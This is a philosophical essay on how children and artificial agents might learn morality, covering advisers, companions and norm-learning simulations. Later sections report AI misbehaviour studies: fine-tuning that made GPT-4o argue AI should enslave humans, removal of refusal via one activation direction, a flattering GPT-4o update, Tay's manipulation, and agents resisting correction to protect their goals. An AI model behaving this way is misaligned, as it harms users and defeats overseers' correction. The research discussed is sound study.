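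The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects to making machines seem more human than they are, because people may come to treat them as more than possessions and companies may exploit the attachment. Children do form such attachments. In a 2012 study by Peter Kahn and colleagues, 90 children aged nine to fifteen played with a humanoid robot, which an experimenter then put in a closet despite its spoken objections. Most believed the robot had feelings and could be a friend, and many thought it deserved fair treatment.

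Both sides assume that what people practise on machines carries over to how they treat other people. If it does, a robot that responds to blame could sustain good habits, and an endlessly patient companion could encourage bad ones. If children keep the two apart, as they mostly seem to do with pretend and real fights, there is little reason to expect either effect. The steering experiment suggests that some habits carry over, at least briefly.

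### Advisers that ask questions

Landes and colleagues think that moral advice improves people only if it improves their motivation. Someone who does the right thing because an app told her to is no better a person, and won't know what to do without the app. She may even get worse, just as people who always follow satellite navigation lose their sense of direction. They therefore want artificial advisers to inspire users rather than command them, and they favour a "Socratic" adviser that questions users about their own reasoning. They note that machines can improve human skill in this way, since professional Go players got better after studying how Go programs play.

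If readers follow advice just as readily without reasons as with them, as the experiments on trolley advice suggest, adding an explanation won't by itself turn an authority into an inspiration. A Socratic adviser avoids the problem by not giving a verdict. Instead of telling Leo he was wrong, it might ask what Sam expected when he sent the message. But Leo can take the question to a chatbot that will give him an answer, and Cheng's participants preferred the chatbot that agreed with them.

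Artificial advisers for the young should not be purely Socratic. Leo's nursery teacher gave him rules as well as questions, and at three he needed to stop hitting before he could understand why. On Heyes's account, people inherit much of their moral competence from others who already have it, which involves trusting them a good deal. Landes and colleagues are right about the goal of moral education, but a child has to begin with some deference.

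Another worry is that relying on such advisers will narrow moral thought. Supporters sometimes compare them to calculators, since pupils who learn to use calculators well can become better at mental arithmetic. But calculators give the right answers, whereas a moral adviser contains only the part of morality its makers managed to capture, and busy people have every reason to accept its output. If nearly everyone used the same adviser, they would share its blind spots. Later researchers studying human morality might find only the parts of it that had survived this reliance on machines.

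There is a little evidence for this kind of narrowing outside morality. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported in 2024 that, compared with short stories written without help, those written with ideas from a language model were judged more creative but were more similar to each other. The effect on moral thought would depend on what the adviser replaced. A teenager in a strict and isolated community might meet a wider range of moral views through a chatbot than at home.

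### Growing up with one

In his thesis *Human-Artificial Intelligence Symbiosis*, Miletić (2021) proposes giving children an artificial companion that adapts to each child's moral development. It would offer ethical advice and try to recognise the child's emotions, to strengthen her motivation and emotional stability. He models this on the partnership between police officers and their dogs, in which each contributes what the other lacks. He also warns that unequal access to such companions could deepen inequalities of power, and he favours regulation.

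If the companion worked as Miletić hopes, it would provide well-timed scaffolding, because it could adjust its questions to what the child can almost do. It could also spend far more time with a child than the volunteers did in the German mentoring programme. But much of that programme's effect seems to have come from contact with a very prosocial adult. A child can see a mentor give up an afternoon for her, and it's unclear whether a companion's example of kindness would work when the companion gives up nothing.

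No long-term study has shown how growing up with such a companion affects moral development. In a 2025 preprint, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues reported one of the longer experiments on chatbot use, which followed 981 adults for four weeks but didn't measure moral judgement. Those who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and socialised less with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as resulting from it.

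The mentoring trial suggests a better study design. Researchers could randomly offer some families an artificial companion that asks children about other people's feelings, and offer others one that only helps with homework. Two years later, they could measure how much the children share, whether they notice when someone is hurt, and how they handle a quarrel. They would also need to ask the other child in the quarrel, because the two children may disagree about how well one of them apologised.

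## Could artificial agents learn morality by taking part in human networks?

An artificial companion that talked with Leo for years would, like him, spend those years in human company. If children use general abilities to learn morality from the people around them, a machine with similar abilities and similar company might learn it too. A moral grammarian would expect the machine to need a moral grammar first.

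### Growing up among people

Railton asks how an artificial system might become sensitive to ethical concerns, that is, reliably detect what matters ethically in a situation and respond appropriately. He doubts that anyone could program this in. Philosophers still disagree about the basic principles, and even an agreed principle, such as keeping promises, doesn't specify when circumstances have changed so much that a promise no longer binds. Children learn such things from experience, and he thinks machines could too. They could watch people for countless hours, predict what each person will do next, and work as apprentices on shared tasks. A self-driving car in a crowded car park at Christmas has to work out what other drivers want, and when to insist or give way.

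Learning morality by taking part in human networks would work only if moral judgement draws on a general understanding of people. Railton supports that idea with two more trolley cases that he put to his students. In Beckon, you beckon a large man towards you. He steps onto the track, and the trolley hits him and stops before it reaches the five. In Wave, you signal to the five to step aside, and another man who sees the signal steps onto the track and dies. Between 60% and 70% of students reject beckoning, while 70% to 90% accept waving. Double effect also separates these two cases, but it treats Loop like Beckon, even though about 80% of the students approve of turning the train in Loop.

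The students' answers about trust fit better. Most said they would trust a roommate less if she had acted in Footbridge or Beckon, but not if she had acted in Switch, Loop or Wave. Railton infers that they judge an act partly by asking what kind of person would do it, though he acknowledges that these were informal classroom polls. If he is right, a machine that had learned to predict people and decide whom to rely on would already have much of what it needs for moral judgement.

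He doesn't think an artificial agent would also need feelings. People understand each other partly by reliving each other's emotions, but a machine could infer what someone wants and give that weight for its own sake. He compares this to translation. A program that has never felt nostalgia could still render "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" rather than the flat "snows of previous years". Governments and companies also make agreements and follow rules without feelings of their own.

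The difficulty is getting a system to care about other people's wishes, since it could model them perfectly without caring. Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra (2025), in *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence*, hope that machines able to infer what others believe and want could grow into a "socio-cognitive niche", as people do. One of their examples is Cicero, a program that beat expert players at Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Its human opponents didn't know it was a program. It modelled their aims well, predicted what they would do and negotiated with them, but it used this knowledge to win.

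Railton proposes starting machines off with a readiness to trust and cooperate, like the one he attributes to infants. Chai and Railton accept that current agents have inherited no such readiness, because natural selection favoured sociable people over millennia and no comparable process has shaped AI. They conclude that the "upbringing" of artificial agents needs as much attention as that of children. They also think such agents would have their own reasons to accept moral rules, because any agent with goals does better where others can't coerce or deceive it, and an agent powerful enough to dominate the rest would threaten other machines as well as people.

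This is social contract reasoning, and it protects only those who have something to offer or threaten. Mia is upset for Sam without having considered what he could do for her. Railton expects people to be more valuable to intelligent machines as partners than as servants, but then people's safety would depend on their staying useful.

### Learning the local rules

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and their colleagues approach this question through punishment and approval. In 2022, Raphael Köster, Hadfield, Leibo and others published an experiment in which simulated agents foraged for berries. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the poison acted so slowly that the agents struggled to learn to avoid it. They learned better when other agents punished anyone who ate it, and better still when a harmless berry was also taboo, because the pointless rule gave them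 more practice at enforcement. The experiment involved no humans, and simulated agents learning by trial and error are very different from Mia. Still, the result raises the possibility that rules about shoes help children learn how rules work.

In a later model by Eugene Vinitsky, Leibo and colleagues, each agent watches which acts others publicly approve or punish and forms its own idea of what is acceptable. A bandwagon effect then stabilises the norm. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, point out that sanctions are often private, so a newcomer may see too few to learn from. Human groups partly solve this by having chiefs, elders or courts announce what deserves punishment, so that everybody punishes the same things. The newcomer then has to find out which of these authorities the group obeys.

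Sarkar and colleagues, who include Hadfield, put a language-model agent in this position. It arrived in a farming village with the instruction to "be a good citizen". One or more chiefs announced which fruit to pick, and villagers with scripted behaviour criticised anyone who picked the wrong one. In some runs the agent had a "normative module", which works roughly as follows:

1. Predict whether the villagers would criticise a possible action.
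2. Predict whether each chief would criticise it.
3. Reduce the weight of any chief whose verdicts don't match the villagers' reactions.
4. Choose an action that the chiefs who still carry weight would accept.

Suppose the module halves a chief's weight after each mismatch. If two chiefs start with a weight of 1 and one of them is wrong three times, that chief's weight falls to 1/8. The other chief then has about 89% of the total weight.

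In one experiment the village had a single chief, whom the villagers ignored. The agent with the module wrongly obeyed the chief when there was only one villager, but almost never did when there were five. The agent without the module kept obeying the chief even when villagers criticised it for doing so. In another experiment there were several chiefs, and all the villagers followed the same chief. The agent with the module picked the right fruit at least 90% of the time, while the agent without it often failed to settle on that fruit. The researchers ran each version three times, and no humans took part.

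The module is a simple version of Sripada and Stich's norm-acquisition mechanism, built by engineers rather than evolved. The experiment supports a modular account at least as well as a niche account, because the agent without the module learned less in the same surroundings. But the underlying model was GPT-4, and newer models might not need the module.

The procedure does not distinguish good norms from bad ones. If the villagers had criticised anyone who was kind to strangers, the agent would have learned to be unkind. *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024), which proposes a way for language-model agents to create, spread and evaluate norms, acknowledges that harmful norms could arise among them. Chai and Railton want artificial agents to learn local norms while giving weight to principles that most societies share, such as fairness and non-aggression. They also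 want agents to be able to question what people ask of them, as three- and four-year-olds do, but an agent that only tries to avoid criticism could not do this.

### Learning from how people play

In *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) used human behaviour instead of scripted villagers. 300 American adults, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, played a cooking game. Each player made onion soup for points beside a bot that had to walk further for its onions. The player could leave an onion on a bridge between their kitchens, which helped the bot but slowed the player down.

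In the first round, Latino players gave away an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players 0.14. The variation within each group was larger than this gap, and ethnicity, gender, age and politics together explained only 8% of the differences in sharing.

The researchers then trained artificial agents by inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it, whereas the inverse method starts with behaviour and finds a reward that would explain it. The program guesses how rewarding each situation in the kitchen is, works out how an agent seeking those rewards would move, compares this with what the players did, and adjusts its guess. To measure what each agent had learned, the researchers calculated:

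sharing ratio = average reward per step when sharing an onion / average reward per step when cooking with it

The agent trained on Latino players had a higher ratio than the one trained on White players, both in the original kitchen and in six layouts that neither agent had trained on. This is a form of generalisation, since both agents had learned values they could apply when the amount they had to give up to help changed.

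The agents learned only from recordings of humans playing, so nobody reacted to what an agent did. By Heyes's test the agents were learning *about* people, because they would have learned to share just as well from players who left onions on the bridge by mistake. The researchers had also chosen which features of the game an agent could value, including an onion on the bridge and an onion in the other cook's hands, so the agents never had to discover that the other cook's difficulty mattered.

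An agent that learns a group's average behaviour also learns its faults. If it were trained on the choices of the Delhi pupils who preferred slow rich teammates to fast poor ones, it would learn the same preference. Oliveira and colleagues consider their agents' ability to adapt as a community's values change an advantage, but an agent that only imitates could not contribute to such change.

### Villages without people

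In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested whether language models could develop conventions among themselves. In their main experiments, 24 agents met in random pairs. In each meeting, both chose a name from a short list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent meetings, yet whole populations settled on a single name. Populations also favoured certain names even when individual agents had no preference, and a minority that kept choosing a different name could overturn a convention.

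No humans took part. The result shows that a shared convention can arise without anyone planning it, and that examining one agent alone may not reveal how a group will behave. But unlike Leo, who has to give up the truck, the agents don't have to give anything up to agree on a name.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave their agents harder choices in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, which simulated a band of hunter-gatherers who could collect plants, hunt, share, rob, fight and have children. Each run began with eight agents, two of each moral type. Universal agents helped everyone, reciprocal agents helped those who would help in return, kin-focused agents helped only their families, and selfish agents helped nobody. The table gives the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps.

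| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival and that selfishness does badly in every setting. Universal agents survived in 12 of the 20 runs and selfish agents in 4. But selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones when food was plentiful, and each of the other settings had only four runs. The researchers' explanations are more interesting than the totals. They say universal agents benefited when agents couldn't see each other's types because their behaviour never looked hostile, and that when food was scarce, selfish agents saw one another as rivals and attacked first.

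The simulation involved no humans, and its agents did not learn their morality. The researchers assigned each agent a moral type, and children inherited their parents' type. The simulation therefore tests which dispositions help a group member survive, not how a learner acquires them. The language model's training text must also include many stories in which selfish people turn on each other, so the agents may have been imitating those stories.

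### What a chatbot's position provides

None of these experiments put an artificial learner among people who responded to it for months. Chatbots come closer to this in everyday use, so we can compare their position with that of a human learner. A human learner gets long exposure, feedback driven by norms and graded participation, is held responsible, and has a stake in the outcome.

A chatbot gets long exposure through its training text, but mostly before it deals with any users. Mia, by contrast, hears about sharing on the same afternoon that she fights over a truck.

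A language model also gets feedback from people, who compare pairs of its answers. Developers use their choices to train the model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some raters' choices will express norms they accept themselves, as Heyes's condition requires, but other raters may be following a company's instructions or may prefer answers that flatter them. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had become too flattering, and said that extra training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was partly to blame.

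Some developers also use written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and a model also judges which answers follow them better. The people who wrote the list presumably accept those principles, so the model can learn their norms much as a learner driver learns a council's norms from a road sign. But the list doesn't contain the many small reactions that teach a child how to apply a principle.

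Graded participation is only partly present. Developers set harder tasks as models improve, and agents now do real work, such as writing software. But a coding agent can find out within seconds whether its program passes a test, while the companion may never learn whether Leo and Sam made up.

The effect of holding a system responsible depends on what it retains afterwards. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Chai and Railton count memory among the components that most modern agents already have. In a typical chatbot, the software stores notes or past conversations and supplies them again later, but the trained network stays the same until the company trains it further. If Leo tells his companion chatbot that its joke about Sam was cruel, it may avoid such jokes with Leo next week. It could still make the same joke to Mia, because the note is stored in Leo's account. A child who heard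 the same complaint could apply it to everyone she knows.

A company may collect such complaints and use them to train a later version of the chatbot. That is a kind of learning, but the improvement comes in a later version than the one that apologized. A chatbot can apologize very well without getting any of the practice that, in McGeer's view, makes people more responsible.

Researchers are developing ways for models to keep adapting during use, which Chai and Railton consider important for agents in changing surroundings. This would make a machine's situation more like a child's, but it would also expose the machine to harmful influences. In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay got it to post racist abuse within a day of its release.

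The companion has no stake in the outcome. It has no toys of its own, and it loses nothing if its advice ends one of Leo's friendships.

### Can moral sensitivity be removed?

Railton thinks that learning morality socially would also make machines safer. If designers add ethics to a finished intelligence, someone could presumably remove it without making the system less intelligent. But if moral sensitivity develops together with the ability to learn from others, removing it should damage the system's general intelligence. He cites psychopaths' poor attention and foresight as suggestive evidence.

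In an experiment published in 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which the answers contained code with security flaws and did not disclose them. None of the examples discussed ethics. When the researchers later asked questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes gave dangerous advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. It gave such harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it.

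Neither Betley's team nor Railton connects this result with Railton's claim, but it seems to count against him. A small amount of narrow training made the model behave badly across many subjects, yet it could still answer fluently. Later work by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues strengthens this impression. They used examples such as bad medical advice to produce models that gave harmful answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers remained coherent.

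Coherence is a low standard of intelligence, however, and Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) provide a better test. They studied 13 openly available chat models and found that erasing a single direction in a model's internal activity largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests. The models still scored about as well as before on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. Refusing harmful requests is only a small part of morality, but the researchers could largely remove it with little loss of intelligence.

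Railton could reply that these models still recognise what is harmful. Someone who sets out to give dangerous advice has to know what is dangerous, so the training may have changed how the models used their moral knowledge without removing it. This seems plausible, and it also explains why the damage spread beyond code. If a model represents many kinds of wrongdoing as related, training it to deceive people about code could make it worse in general. But Railton's definition of moral sensitivity includes responding appropriately, which the training changed. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can likewise know the norms without being guided by them.

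The other reply is that he was describing machines that learn ethics while becoming intelligent, whereas developers train most of a chatbot's good conduct into a model that can already talk and reason. Current models are therefore closer to the design he warned against. He also emphasises intelligence in groups, and a team of deceptive models might solve problems badly even if each member did well alone. Both points are worth testing. For now, the evidence suggests that a language model's general intelligence is hard to separate from its knowledge of right and wrong but can readily be separated from good conduct.

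### The right answer for the right reason

A system can also give good answers without moral competence. Researchers usually test a model by describing a dilemma and asking for a verdict, but whoever writes the description has already picked out what matters. Mia has to do that herself, by noticing Sam's face in a noisy room.

Daniel Kilov, Seth Lazar and colleagues tested this difference in 2025 by comparing six language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On standard moral stories, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. But when the researchers wrote new stories that hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. Developers have since released better models, which may have closed the gap.

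Other tests have found that models' verdicts depend on irrelevant wording. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that most of the models they studied were biased towards answering "no", so a model's advice on the same dilemma could reverse when the question swapped what "yes" and "no" meant. In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that researchers test whether models give suitable answers because of the morally relevant considerations. For instance, a model that had memorised discussions of Footbridge should do badly when researchers change a morally relevant detail of the case.

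Defenders of the models can point out that people would fail some of these tests too. Most people who approved of Denise and condemned Frank couldn't name a difference that mattered to them between the two cases. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect explanations, but it is less helpful against the finding about hidden facts, because one has to notice what matters before explaining it.

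An older objection is that no set of rules can capture what a good person notices. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that however carefully someone writes the rules, applying them mechanically will sometimes be plainly wrong. This is a strong argument against programming ethics into a machine, and Railton largely agrees with it. He cites W. D. Ross, who held that duties such as keeping promises and preventing harm can conflict, and that no strict rule determines which is weightier. But neural networks can learn to recognise faces or translate poems without anyone writing down the rules, so a lack of rules doesn't show that a machine can't learn moral sensitivity. Whether it learns the right sensitivity depends on its examples and on whether anyone corrects its mistakes.

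### Having nothing to lose

Chai and Railton see little reason to think that current agents have conscious experiences such as pain. Many people would conclude that these agents can't really understand why cruelty is wrong, but the philosopher Jen Semler argues that moral agency doesn't require consciousness.

People born unable to feel pain provide a partial test. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues found that twelve such patients judged pain from other people's faces about as well as a comparison group, although they tended to underestimate it in written descriptions of injuries. So a person can recognise a kind of suffering without having felt it. But these patients had felt fear, sadness and disappointment, and could use those experiences to understand why pain matters. A machine without any experiences would have to rely entirely on what it had learned about other people. It might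 recognise distress that way, but it is less clear that it would care about it.

Holding artificial agents accountable is a more practical problem. Chai and Railton argue that an agent doesn't need feelings to have something at stake. If it has goals, we can set it back by limiting its resources or freedom of action, and if it depends on others' trust, it has a reason to protect its reputation. Courts and regulators already fine companies and break them up, although companies have no feelings. But these penalties work largely through people, such as managers who fear losing their jobs, and a program has no such people inside it.

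It is also hard to say what we would be penalising. As Chai and Railton acknowledge, an artificial agent may run partly in a car and partly on distant computers, work with other agents in a single process, and receive continual updates. They think the producer or the user should be responsible for now. This makes sense as law, but it would probably not teach the agent morality, just as fining Leo's parents whenever he snatches a toy would not teach Leo if nobody told him about it.

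Developers may have good reasons not to give machines a larger stake, because an agent with something to lose has a reason to resist correction. Leo's attachment to his toys helps him understand Sam's, but it also makes him refuse to let go of the truck. We accept this risk with three-year-olds because they are small enough for adults to take the truck away. Chai and Railton warn that artificial agents may protect themselves from human intervention to pursue their goals.

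### A different kind of learner

People may also be unable or unwilling to treat machines as moral learners. Railton asked his students whether a self-driving car should swerve to avoid five pedestrians if this would kill its passenger. Over several years, the share who approved rose from 35% to 65%. He suggests that students at first thought of the car as somewhat like a person, and later thought about which general rule would be best for traffic. If so, familiarity made them less inclined to judge the car's character. That may lead to better traffic rules, but McGeer thinks that other people's resentment and trust help us become responsible, and a machine that nobody resents or trusts as they would a person would not get that help.

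Misunderstanding is also more likely between people and machines than between people. Chai and Railton point out that humans can use their similar bodies and childhoods to work out what someone else is thinking, and that even this often fails across cultures. A child who looks away after breaking something is probably ashamed, and an adult can respond to that. When a chatbot writes that it is ashamed, the adult has much less reason to believe it, so they can't easily tell what to teach it next.

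A chatbot's experience, unlike a child's, is also divided up. The same network may be talking with thousands of people at once, and none of those conversations need affect the others. Leo learned something about friendship because he was the one who read out Sam's message, the one Sam stopped speaking to, and the one who had to decide whether to apologise.
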